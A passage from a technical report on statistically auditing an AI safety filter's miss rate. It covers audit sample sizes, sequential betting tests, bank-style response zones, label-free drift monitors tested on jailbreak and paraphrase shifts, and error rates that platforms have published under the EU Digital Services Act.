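A larger audit would not change that. If the operator labelled every harmful request for a year and found that the true FNR was 7 percent, the result would still be consistent with the average guarantee, because about one calibration in ten gives a rate at least that high. Only a larger calibration set narrows the range of true FNRs consistent with the guarantee. Marques calculates that calibrating on at least 1,806 examples gives a 95 percent probability that the true FNR will be within one percentage point of a 5 percent target.

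Operators can also check their calibration code for bugs before launch. They can repeat the calibration on many random splits of their labelled data and compare the average error rate with the rate the theory predicts. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, a poor match probably means the code has a bug.

### Failing to find a breach is not evidence of compliance

If the audit had found 22 misses, the p-value would have been far above 5 percent, and the operator could have reported that the test found no breach. That result would not show that the filter meets its target. To show that it does, the operator has to reject the hypothesis that the FNR is 5 percent or more, which requires the upper confidence bound to fall below 5 percent.

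With 400 harmful requests and one-sided 95 percent bounds, 12 or fewer misses show compliance with a 5 percent target, 28 or more show a breach, and 13 to 27 show neither. A filter whose true FNR is exactly 5 percent will have between 13 and 27 misses about 92 percent of the time, so an operator that wants to demonstrate compliance needs a filter whose true FNR is clearly below the target.

The difference between finding no breach and proving compliance matters most in small audits. With 20 harmful requests, a test at the 5 percent level finds a breach only if there are four or more misses. A filter that misses 15 percent of harmful requests would pass such an audit about 65 percent of the time. A regulator that asks only for "no breach" therefore rewards operators for labelling as few requests as possible. Requiring proof of compliance would make operators label enough requests to show that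 the filter meets its target.

### How many harmful requests an audit needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a breach of a given size. If the true FNR is 7 percent, an audit of 400 harmful requests detects the breach only about 53 percent of the time. To raise the power, the operator needs a larger sample, which it can estimate with a standard approximation:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

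Here p₀ is the target and p₁ is the true rate. The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5 percent significance level, and 0.842 to 80 percent power.

| True FNR | Correct finding | Harmful requests needed | Random requests to label |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 3% | Compliance | 630 | 126,000 |
| 4% | Compliance | 2,740 | 548,000 |
| 6% | Breach | 3,120 | 624,000 |
| 7% | Breach | 820 | 164,000 |
| 10% | Breach | 150 | 30,000 |

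Distinguishing a true error rate of 7 percent from a target of 5 percent takes about 820 confirmed harmful requests. Finding that many by purely random sampling, at a minute per label, would take one reviewer about a year and a half. Halving the difference between the true rate and the target roughly quadruples the sample needed, so monthly audits can realistically detect only large breaches.

### Weighted samples

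None of these formulas applies directly to the stratified audit, because its labelled requests represent different numbers of unlabelled ones. The audit would label about 343 harmful requests, of which 20 would be misses. Entering 20 out of 343 into the binomial formula would give an FNR of 5.8 percent and an interval that is far too narrow.

For a weighted sample, the operator can work out the variance of the estimated misses M and the estimated catches C separately and combine them. If F is the FNR,

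Var(F) ≈ [(1 − F)² × Var(M) + F² × Var(C)] / (M + C)²

The standard errors from that audit are about 134 for the misses and 209 for the catches, which gives the FNR a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of only 73 harmful requests would be equally precise.

The approximation fails when reviewers find no misses in a group, because the formula then assigns that group zero uncertainty. A safer method computes an exact bound for each group and divides the allowed 5 percent error among the groups. If reviewers find 323 catches, 20 misses just below the threshold and none among the 3,000 low-scoring requests, this method puts the FNR between about 2 and 28 percent. That range is too wide to show whether the operator meets the target, even after 5,500 labels.

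### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A 5 percent test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once. If the filter is on target and the operator audits 400 fresh harmful requests every month, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is about 45 percent.

Checking a running total on a dashboard every day also raises the false-alarm rate, though more slowly than independent tests would, because the daily results are similar. Someone who keeps checking indefinitely will eventually find a "significant" result, even if the filter is exactly on target.

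In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used simulated coin flips to test a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong at most 10 percent of the time. The bound stayed within that limit at any single sample size. But when they recomputed it as the data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10 percent.

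The effect can be severe. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to monitor systems that a language model grades, ran a rolling version of an ordinary test on data streams in which nothing had changed. The test, which the paper describes as the industry default, raised false alarms on 75 percent of the streams from one dataset and 67 percent from another. A test designed for continuous monitoring raised them on about 3 percent.

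One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, for example by running the i-th check at a significance level proportional to 1/i². Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this makes the bounds wider than necessary, because it ignores how much successive checks have in common.

### A test based on betting

A better method treats the test as a game in which an auditor bets against the filter. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and, before seeing each harmful request's outcome, chooses a stake λ between 0 and 20. The outcome X is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and the capital is then multiplied by

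1 + λ × (X − 0.05)

If the true FNR is 5 percent, the multiplier averages 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. If the FNR is lower, the auditor loses money on average. The upper limit of 20 keeps the capital from becoming negative.

If the filter meets its target, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which dates from the 1930s. To see why it holds when α is 0.05, suppose the auditor stops betting once the capital reaches 20. Stopping is the same as staking nothing, so the average capital across all possible runs is still at most 1. If more than 5 percent of runs reached 20, those runs alone would bring the average above 1, and the others could not offset this because capital is never negative. The auditor can therefore report a breach at the 5 percent level whenever the capital reaches 20, however often anyone checks the capital.

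A stake of about 0.42 suits an auditor who suspects an FNR of 7 percent. Each miss then multiplies the capital by 1.4 (7 percent divided by 5 percent) and each catch by about 0.979 (93 percent divided by 95 percent). If the third of five requests is a miss, the game goes like this:

| Request | Outcome | Multiplier | Capital |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Catch | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 2 | Catch | 0.979 | 0.958 |
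| 3 | Miss | 1.400 | 1.342 |
| 4 | Catch | 0.979 | 1.313 |
| 5 | Catch | 0.979 | 1.286 |

After 28 misses and 372 catches, the capital is about 4.5, well short of 20. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains that 1 divided by the highest capital so far works as a p-value. If 4.5 is the highest, that p-value is 0.22, compared with 0.048 for the fixed test. It is higher because this test allows checking at any time.

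In return, the auditor can stop early when the filter is very bad. With the same stake, the capital would reach 20 after about 45 requests on average if the filter missed 25 percent of harmful requests. At a true FNR of 7 percent, reaching 20 would take a little over 800 requests on average, close to the 820 that the fixed test needs for 80 percent power.

An auditor who keeps the stake fixed at 0.42 will probably never detect a breach if the true FNR is between 5 and about 5.9 percent, because the auditor tends to lose money at those rates. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops strategies that adjust the stake to the outcomes so far. The test remains valid as long as the auditor sets each stake before seeing the next outcome.

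### Confidence sequences and a moving error rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also use the game to estimate the error rate. The auditor plays a separate game against every candidate rate and, at any moment, keeps the rates against which the capital has not reached 20. The result is a confidence sequence, which Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define as a series of confidence intervals that is valid over an unlimited period. There is a 95 percent chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate, whereas an ordinary 95 percent interval has that chance only at one sample size fixed in advance.

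If the auditor bets on 7 percent in each game, 28 misses among 400 requests rule out rates below about 4.3 percent, compared with 5.02 percent for the fixed test. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, point out that betting methods let an investigator keep collecting data for any reason. An auditor who ends the month with capital of 4.5 can label another 400 requests and carry the capital over, whereas the fixed test would need a correction for testing a second time.

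Podkopaev and Ramdas apply confidence sequences to deployed models. Their method allows for uncertainty about the model's error rate at launch by calculating an upper bound on it from labelled data collected before deployment. It also calculates a lower bound on the current error rate, which it updates as labels arrive, and raises an alarm once this lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a margin the operator considers acceptable. If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5 percent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

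One test of the method used a model that reads handwritten digits, with the margin set at 10 percentage points. Of the distortions tested, only shifting the digits raised the alarm consistently, although people would probably find it the least troublesome. In simulated data with 1,000 examples from before deployment, the uncertainty about the starting rate was about 2.5 percentage points. That is half the invented filter's 5 percent target, so comparing the realised rate directly with the target, which the method also allows, would be more sensitive.

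When the error rate changes over time, the method tracks the average since launch, which can hide a recent increase. If a filter had an FNR of 3 percent over its first 1,000 audited harmful requests and 10 percent afterwards, its average would reach 5 percent only after another 400 audited harmful requests.

The auditor can avoid this by starting a new test at every request and raising an alarm when any of them rejects. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Lorden that the average wait for a false alarm is then at least 1/α requests, which is only 20 for α = 5 percent. An operator that audits 4,800 harmful requests a year and accepts about one false alarm a year should raise an alarm only when the capital in some test reaches 4,800. Detecting a rise to 7 percent would then take about 2,250 requests with the stake used above. Larger rises take less time to detect, and *Sequential change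 detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected delay is inversely related to the size of the increase.

All of these methods need reference labels, and stratified samples require versions that handle unequal weights. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) provides an approximate version, but such approximations depend on large samples and are risky when reviewers have found only a few misses.

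### Several groups and overlapping windows

If an operator tests ten languages separately at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 40 percent even when the filter is on target. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each language to 0.5 percent. If the 400 harmful requests are spread evenly, each language has 40, and the operator would need to find seven misses, a rate of 17.5 percent, to report a breach in any one language.

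An operator that instead wants to claim that the filter meets its target in every language can test each language at the full 5 percent level. If the claim is false, at least one language is in breach, and that language has at most a 5 percent chance of passing its test. But every language must pass, and each test needs at least 59 harmful requests, the same minimum as for the confidence guarantee.

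The auditor can also combine groups by betting. They put a tenth of the starting capital on each language and report a breach in at least one language if the total reaches 20. This works even if errors in different languages are related, because the total still averages at most 1 when the filter is on target.

Overlapping windows create the opposite problem by making one event look like many. If a dashboard shows the FNR for the last 30 days, one bad day affects 30 successive daily figures, so a month of red figures may reflect a single incident. The FNR also improves slowly after a repair, because the old misses remain in the window. An auditor must not multiply the capital from overlapping windows, since that would count the same miss repeatedly.

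### How bank regulators respond to bad results

Bank supervisors have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. Banks use models to estimate value-at-risk, a loss that they should exceed on only 1 percent of trading days. Supervisors check the estimate by counting exceptions, the days when the actual loss was larger. Kupiec's *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (1995) is the standard early reference on such tests.

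The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out what should follow from the count. Over 250 trading days an accurate model has 2.5 exceptions on average. The committee, an international group of bank supervisors, considered a single cut-off and rejected it. With a limit of five exceptions, supervisors would reject 10.8 percent of accurate models and still accept 43.9 percent of those with twice the permitted exception rate. It defined three zones instead:

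| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Response in 1996 |
|---|---:|---|
| Green | 0–4 | None |
| Yellow | 5–9 | Capital multiplier normally rises by 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | Capital multiplier rises by 1, almost automatically |

The multiplier determines how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses, so the penalty grows with the strength of the evidence. In the yellow zone, the burden of proof is on the bank to show that its model is sound. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version in force since 2023, keeps the zones but calls the yellow one "amber" and uses different multipliers.

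Several details of the bank rules would suit a safety filter. A day on which the bank cannot compute its loss or its estimate counts as an exception. Under the same rule, a confirmed harmful request would count as a miss if its record did not show what the filter decided, so an operator could not benefit from losing records. Banks also have to document and explain every exception. The 1996 document distinguishes calculation errors and imprecise models from bad luck, and notes that ten exceptions with one cause may deserve a different response from ten separate failures. An auditor could make the same allowance if most of the 28 misses came from one newly discovered jailbreak.

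Other details would not transfer as well. A green-zone result means only that the test found no breach. The formal count is made every quarter and covers the last twelve months of data, so each exception affects about four successive tests. Researchers have begun to use betting tests in this field too. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) credits the approach to Wang, Wang and Ziegel, and notes that many earlier tests of expected shortfall, the measure that newer bank rules use, work only for a fixed sample size.

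The hypothetical operator could set its own zones before the audit begins. The table uses the binomial test on 400 harmful requests and distinguishes compliance from the absence of a proven breach. The last three columns give the chance that the result for a filter with the stated true FNR falls in each zone.

| Misses among 400 | Response fixed in advance | 5% FNR | 7% FNR | 10% FNR |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
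| 0–12 | Report compliance | 4% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 13–27 | Report that the result is inconclusive and enlarge the next sample | 92% | 47% | 2% |
| 28–38 | Lower the threshold unless the operator can show that the filter is sound | 5% | 50% | 39% |
| 39 or more | Lower the threshold at once and recalibrate | <0.01% | 2% | 59% |

With 28 misses, the operator would have to lower the threshold or justify keeping it. It could justify keeping it by labelling a fresh sample, provided it had fixed the sample size and passing score beforehand. Pointing out that the average guarantee allows for unlucky calibrations would not justify keeping it, because users are exposed to the filter's actual FNR whatever the cause.

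## Detecting change before labels arrive

If the hypothetical filter starts to fail on the second day of the month, the operator may not know until reviewers finish labelling several weeks later. The log is available immediately, so operators check it for changes they can detect without labels and treat those changes as warnings.

### What a log shows without labels

An operator can compute four signals every hour at almost no cost.

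| Signal | Worrying cause of a rise or shift | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | The filter blocks more legitimate requests | More harmful requests arrive and the filter catches them |
| Score distribution | Users send harmful requests unlike the calibration examples | A new feature attracts different but harmless requests |
| Share of invalid scores | Requests pass without a score | A faulty app sends empty requests |
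| Disagreement with a second model | One of the models has become less accurate | The operator has updated the second model |

Invalid scores are the easiest to interpret, because a filter cannot classify a request that it never scored. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that disagreement between the two models stays low when a change affects both in the same way, so it can miss the change. This is likely if the models were trained on the same data.

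### Why the signals do not give the error rate

Suppose the invented filter's blocks double from 14,700 to 29,400 a month, raising the block rate to 2.94 percent. The filter's FNR and FPR could still be 5 percent and 1 percent if harmful requests have risen from 5,000 to about 20,600. The same increase in blocks could also mean that the traffic is unchanged and the FPR has risen to about 2.5 percent.

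Suppose the FNR doubles to 10 percent and nothing else changes. The filter catches 4,500 harmful requests instead of 4,750, and total blocks fall from 14,700 to 14,450, a 1.7 percent drop that few operators would investigate.

Combining the signals does not solve the problem. Suppose 250 requests about a new drug appear in the log, all with low scores, and the filter allows them. The FNR is still 5 percent if they are harmless, but it is 9.5 percent if they are harmful, because the filter has then missed 500 of 5,250 harmful requests. The log contains the same texts, scores and decisions in both cases.

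Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this argument in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They construct two situations that look identical without labels and show that any rule that meets its target in both must be needlessly cautious in one. Here, the operator would have to block the drug requests even if they were harmless. Collecting more unlabelled traffic does not help, because it would look the same in both situations. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) likewise concludes that nobody can estimate accuracy on new data without assuming something about how the data changed.

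It would be enough to assume, for example, that harmful requests have become more common while their mix has stayed the same. But an operator can rarely confirm such an assumption without labels.

### A test on card fraud

Banks have the same problem, because they often learn that a payment was fraudulent only weeks later. Solozobov tested three measures that don't need labels: the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of its inputs and the model's uncertainty. The data were 590,540 online card transactions, 3.5 percent of them fraudulent. The model learned from the first 30 days, and Solozobov then altered the next five 30-day windows in three ways. A window counted as detected if the combined indicator fell clearly below its value on the unaltered data. The last column gives the model's F1, which combines precision and recall and was 0.142 on the unaltered data.

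| Alteration | Windows detected | F1 in the last window |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise, and some labels flipped | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Fraud relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The measures missed the most damaging alteration, which was certain in advance because none of them uses the labels. Their successes are also less impressive than they look. In the first window, noise in the inputs triggered a detection even though it did not lower the model's F1 (0.179 with the noise, 0.178 without). A real operator also has no unaltered copy of the same month to compare with.

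Solozobov describes four other kinds of measure but did not test them: disagreement between models, operational signals such as complaints, outcomes that arrive early, and approximate labels from other sources. Some of these might have detected the third alteration. Early outcomes, for example, are labels.

### A sliding-window monitor

The score distribution is the signal that researchers have studied most closely, often with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic:

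D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90 percent of the reference scores are at or below 0.1, but only 70 percent of recent scores are, the gap at 0.1 is 0.20. D is the largest gap across all scores, so it is at least 0.20 here.

Leong built a monitor on this statistic:

1. Store the first 100 or 200 scores as the reference and never update it. If the reference changed with the traffic, it could absorb a slow shift.
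2. Keep a window of the same number of recent scores. When a new score arrives, drop the oldest and recalculate D.
3. Raise an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 simulated streams without any shift, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those maxima. This accounts for repeated checks, but only over streams as long as the simulated ones.

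For the invented filter, such a monitor needs very large samples to detect a rise in the FNR, because harmful requests are only 0.5 percent of the traffic. If the filter scored all of them as harmless, the FNR would rise to 100 percent, but F would move by at most 0.005 at any point. With two samples of n scores each, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) one time in 20 by chance alone, which is 0.19 for samples of 100. To bring this value down to 0.005, the operator would need about 150,000 scores in both the window and the reference. If the FNR only doubled because 250 scores fell below the threshold, F would move by at most 0.00025, and the samples would need about 60 million scores each, or five years of traffic.

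### Leong's 800 runs

Leong tested the monitor on four safety classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models that Leong trained further, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are larger language models. Each run used a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 examples of one of five shifts: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish (Singaporean English), long texts containing a harmful passage, published jailbreaks, or prompts with an adversarial string attached. Each run also had a control stream without a shift. Leong tested every combination of classifier and shift with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs.

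A run counted as a success if the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on the control stream. By this measure, 694 runs (86.8 percent) succeeded. In the other 106, the monitor raised an alarm before the shift began, on the control stream, or both. None of these failures was a missed shift, because every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm.

The average detection delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. It depended heavily on the combination of classifier and shift. Detection took about 24 prompts with DeBERTa's scores on the published jailbreaks, but about 94 with Llama Guard's scores on the Singlish prompts. So an operator can't assume that a delay measured on one filter applies to another.

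The monitor raised false alarms on 2.0 to 9.5 percent of control streams, depending on the classifier. The true rates may be higher, because the control prompts also appeared in one of the streams used to set the threshold. Even the measured rates would be a problem for the invented operator. Each control stream had 500 prompts, and the operator's monthly traffic contains 2,000 stretches of that length, so it would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms a month.

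Mixed traffic raised DeBERTa's false-alarm rate from 4.3 to 23.4 percent in Leong's test, which combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. Setting the threshold on a representative mix lowered the rate to 2.6 percent. Before the test, Leong had removed every prompt that scored above 0.5, including 62 percent of the creative writing, so unfiltered traffic might have caused even more false alarms.

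Leong warns that the 800 runs measure how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The streams switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a filter that scored every new prompt high and correctly blocked it would trigger the alarm. In the shift with long texts, the software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still raised alarms because the texts looked different.

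The switch is also far more abrupt than most real changes. In a separate simulation with a steady trickle of shifted scores, the KS monitor detected at least 80 percent of the shifts only once those scores made up 20 percent of the stream. CUSUM, an older method that accumulates small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4 percent, after about 930 prompts. Even 4 percent is eight times the share of harmful requests in the invented traffic. CUSUM's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It rose to nearly 100 percent in one run on mixed traffic but hardly increased in another run of nominally the same experiment, and Leong did not resolve the contradiction.

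### Repairing the calibration without labels

An alarm would be more useful if the operator could then correct the threshold automatically. One method gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. If Portuguese requests have become twice as common, each Portuguese example counts twice in recalculating the threshold. The method assumes that the mix of requests has changed but that any given request is as likely to be harmful as before.

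Leong estimated the weights by training a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones, using the classifiers' internal representations. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated the two groups perfectly. It scored every calibration example as unlike the new prompts, so all the examples received the same minimum weight and the weighting had almost no effect. The software gave no warning that the method had failed.

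Leong measured the results by coverage. The system lists every label it cannot rule out for a prompt (harmless, harmful or both), and coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is on the list, with a target of 90 percent. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89 to about 18 percent, and reweighting added only 1.5 percentage points. Reweighting raised coverage from about 40 to 79 percent for DeBERTa, the one classifier for which the weights varied usefully.

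On the published jailbreaks, compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69.0 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights became equal again for both models. Leong didn't test whether compression restores coverage on the other shifts.

Even these recoveries are weak evidence that the method works. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, which breaks the method's assumption, and reweighting harmless examples cannot show how a filter scores harmful ones.

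Han and colleagues instead propose labelling a sample of the new traffic as an audit. They set a threshold for each class using the same kind of exact binomial calculation as the confidence guarantee. With two classes, a 5 percent error limit for each and 95 percent confidence overall, a usable threshold requires at least 86 fresh examples per class. Finding 86 harmful requests by random sampling in the invented traffic would take about 17,200 labels.

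### From an alarm to an audit

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) combine an alarm with labelling. They train two small models, called probes, to estimate from a safety classifier's internal state the chance that its verdict is wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and the other handles "unsafe" verdicts. The monitor counts suspicious verdicts and raises an alarm when their rate stays above its normal level. The method needs labels to train the probes but not to monitor the classifier.

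After an alarm, the operator labels 300 items to update the probes and another 300 to test the update. The update passes if, compared with their values before the drift, recall has fallen by at most five percentage points and the share of wrongful blocks has risen by at most five. If it fails, the operator labels 300 more items and tries again, up to four times in total. If every attempt fails, the operator retrains the classifier.

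Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes by adding ten kinds of harmful material, all new to the probes, to recorded traffic for Llama Guard 3. An update passed in 79 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, the mean 870 and the maximum 1,500. At a minute per label, 600 labels take ten hours. The labels came from GPT-5 Nano, a small language model whose labels matched human labels about 93 percent of the time on this dataset.

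Recall improved in 44 of the 79 episodes that passed, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, so in many cases the old probe may have been adequate before the update. The pass mark is also loose, since the hypothetical filter could still pass if its false negative rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent.

A filter that rarely receives harmful requests would require more labelling work. In one episode, 47 of the 300 test items were unsafe. The hypothetical operator would have to label about 9,400 random requests to find that many.

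In a separate test, the share of new material rose steadily from zero to 30 percent over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5 percent, after roughly 400 new items had arrived. It also raised alarms on 14 of 90 streams without drift. A KS monitor, which uses only the classifier's scores, detected all 100 drifts slightly later, at a median share of 13.4 percent, and raised no false alarms. An operator without access to the classifier's internal state therefore loses little by using scores alone to detect this kind of drift. A third monitor, based on the accuracy estimate from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, raised alarms on all 90 streams without drift. An increase in the share of low-confidence items, from 6.1 percent during calibration to 7.3 percent afterwards, was enough to trigger it.

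Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences in which one kind of harmful material followed another. After each successful update, they added the latest material to the reference, so that the monitor would treat it as normal. In two sequences, the final material, fraud in one and "material harm" in the other, raised no alarm, although the monitor had detected both every time when they arrived alone. By then, harmful material from earlier rounds made up 54 and 43 percent of the references, and the new material barely changed the counts. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the classifier was missing these items.

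A frozen reference, as in Leong's monitor, avoids this problem but would keep raising alarms about any lasting change, even a harmless one. One compromise is to update the reference only after an audit and keep the original as a second comparison.

### When to spend labels

The operator should keep labelling a random sample every month, whether or not there are alarms, because only that sample can reveal a failure that leaves the signals unchanged. The operator can also hold extra labels in reserve and decide how to use them based on the alarms.

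The size of the reserve limits how sensitive the monitor can be. A reserve of 1,200 labels a month is enough for two audits of 600. A monitor with 40 false alarms a month would use that up in the first day or two, so the operator would have to raise the alarm threshold until false alarms came about once a month. The KS monitor would then miss even more small shifts.

After an alarm, the operator can check the audit records for a cause before labelling anything. A new model version, a jump in invalid scores or a change confined to one language or product may explain the alarm. The operator should also start storing more full texts from the affected traffic.

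An alarm is most valuable when it narrows the search. Suppose the operator traces a change to 10,000 allowed requests from a new feature, and reviewers label 1,000 of them and find none harmful. The 95 percent upper bound on misses in that group is then about 30. If reviewers had spread the 1,000 labels over the 970,000 low-scoring requests and found none harmful, the bound would be about 2,900. If they do find misses among the new feature's requests, the operator can treat those requests as a separate group in the monthly estimate, with their own inclusion probability.

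## Error rates that platforms and AI developers have published

The invented operator can estimate its own error rates because it holds the records and can pay reviewers to label them. Outsiders have to rely on what companies publish. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires social networks to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. AI developers mostly choose which figures to release.

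### What the Digital Services Act asks for

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires providers to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must also break these indicators down by each official language of the member states (Article 42(2)(c)).

Accuracy literally means the share of all decisions that were right. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object that this measure does not suit problems where one class is rare, and that the Act does not specify which data and whose judgements to measure against. Based on the Act's purpose, they argue that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall.

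The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) includes a template in which platforms must report "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", with separate rows for each classifier or other type of system. The instructions for these rows contain no formulas. If a platform looked only at content it had removed automatically, as the wording suggests, it would find no misses, so recall would always be 100 percent and accuracy would equal precision. To calculate a useful recall, a platform has to include content its systems left up, and the instructions don't specify how to find it.

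The template lists false negative and false positive rates only as examples of what platforms may discuss in a text field. It has no column for a target, a sample size or a margin of error. Facebook's reported recall of 0.52 could therefore be based on 100 violating posts or 100,000. With 100, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 0.42 to 0.62. Platforms must describe their methodology, but in no more than 5,000 characters.

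### The first harmonised reports

Very large platforms first had to use the template for the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the reports of the eight largest social networks in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The platforms reported the figures in the first three columns below, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

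| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | FNR (1 − recall) | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 48% | up to 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 27% | up to 1.8% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 13% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 7% | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 5% | none possible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 6.2% | 95–98% |
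| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 1.4% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 99.85% | 1.1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 0.04% | 59% |

Facebook and Instagram broke down their figures by all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn by 22 and X by only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. (In another passage, Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn's figures as being by country too.) Snapchat explained that it generally does not track the language of content. Pinterest probably gave no breakdown because its content is so visual, and the template excludes image-only violations from the language figures.

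### Why accuracy stays near 1

Accuracy depends on both error rates and on prevalence:

accuracy = 1 − prevalence × FNR − (1 − prevalence) × FPR

When violations are rare, even a very high FNR barely lowers accuracy. If 5,000 of a million posts are violating, a system with Facebook's reported precision and recall removes 2,600 of them, misses the other 2,400 (an FNR of 48 percent) and wrongly removes about 108 other posts. Its accuracy is 99.75 percent, which rounds to 1.00, compared with 99.5 percent for a system that removes nothing.

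Ranking filters by accuracy can put a worse filter ahead of a better one. When the invented filter meets both targets, it makes 10,200 errors in a million requests, so its accuracy is 98.98 percent. Switching it off would let all 5,000 harmful requests through but raise accuracy to 99.5 percent.

The same arithmetic also works in reverse. If a platform calculated accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) on one set of items, the share of that set that was violating must be

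(1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P]

This formula gives the last column of the table, with ranges where rounding matters. Facebook's figures are consistent with a set in which at most 1 percent of items broke the rules, which could be ordinary traffic. X's figures imply that about three in four items were violations, so they are very unlikely to describe everything people post there.

The mix matters because precision falls when violations are rare. X's three figures imply an FPR of about 0.6 percent. If violations made up 0.5 percent of posts, that FPR would reduce X's precision from 99.8 percent to less than half. The real drop would probably be smaller, since a set with so many violations may also contain unusually difficult harmless posts. Even so, X's 0.998 and Facebook's 0.96 should not be read as a ranking.

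Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all describe the same items. For every 1,000 violating posts, its precision and recall imply that it caught 950, missed 50 and wrongly removed 61 non-violating posts. Accuracy would then be at least 950 / 1,061, or about 90 percent, because any correctly passed posts would raise it, but Snapchat reported 84 percent. It may have measured accuracy on different content or weighted its averages differently.

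### What the platforms count as recall

TikTok's recall has an unusual denominator. The company reported that automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6 percent of those automated decisions later proved accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The same figures appear as TikTok's recall and precision.

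"Violating content" here probably means violations that TikTok found. The implied share of 95 to 98 percent supports this reading, because a set of removals and known violations would contain almost no correctly passed posts. If so, the recall is the share of known violations that automation removed, which makes it another case of verification bias. For example, automation might remove 3,752 of 5,000 violating posts, while moderators remove 248 and nobody notices the other 1,000. Recall would then be 93.8 percent among the 4,000 known violations, but only 75 percent among all 5,000.

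Low recall may also be less alarming than it seems. If human moderators remove most of the violations that Facebook's automated systems leave up, a false negative rate of 48 percent for those systems does not mean that half of the violating posts stay online. YouTube's recall of 0.0015 is harder to explain. Combined with YouTube's other figures, it implies that about 10,800 of every million user items break the rules and that automation correctly removes 16 of them. The calculation may count only removals without any human involvement, but this explanation is uncertain because YouTube's report also shows far more automation than the company declared in its individual decision records. YouTube gave ranges instead of averages in this part of its report, so the single values are presumably a summary by Trujillo and colleagues.

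Meta also publishes a worldwide precision figure for all removals, which it put at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives averages of about 91 and 92 percent for the first half of 2026. These figures are lower than the European ones of 96 and 97 percent, which cover only automated systems. The gap may reflect mistakes by human moderators, regional differences or different samples.

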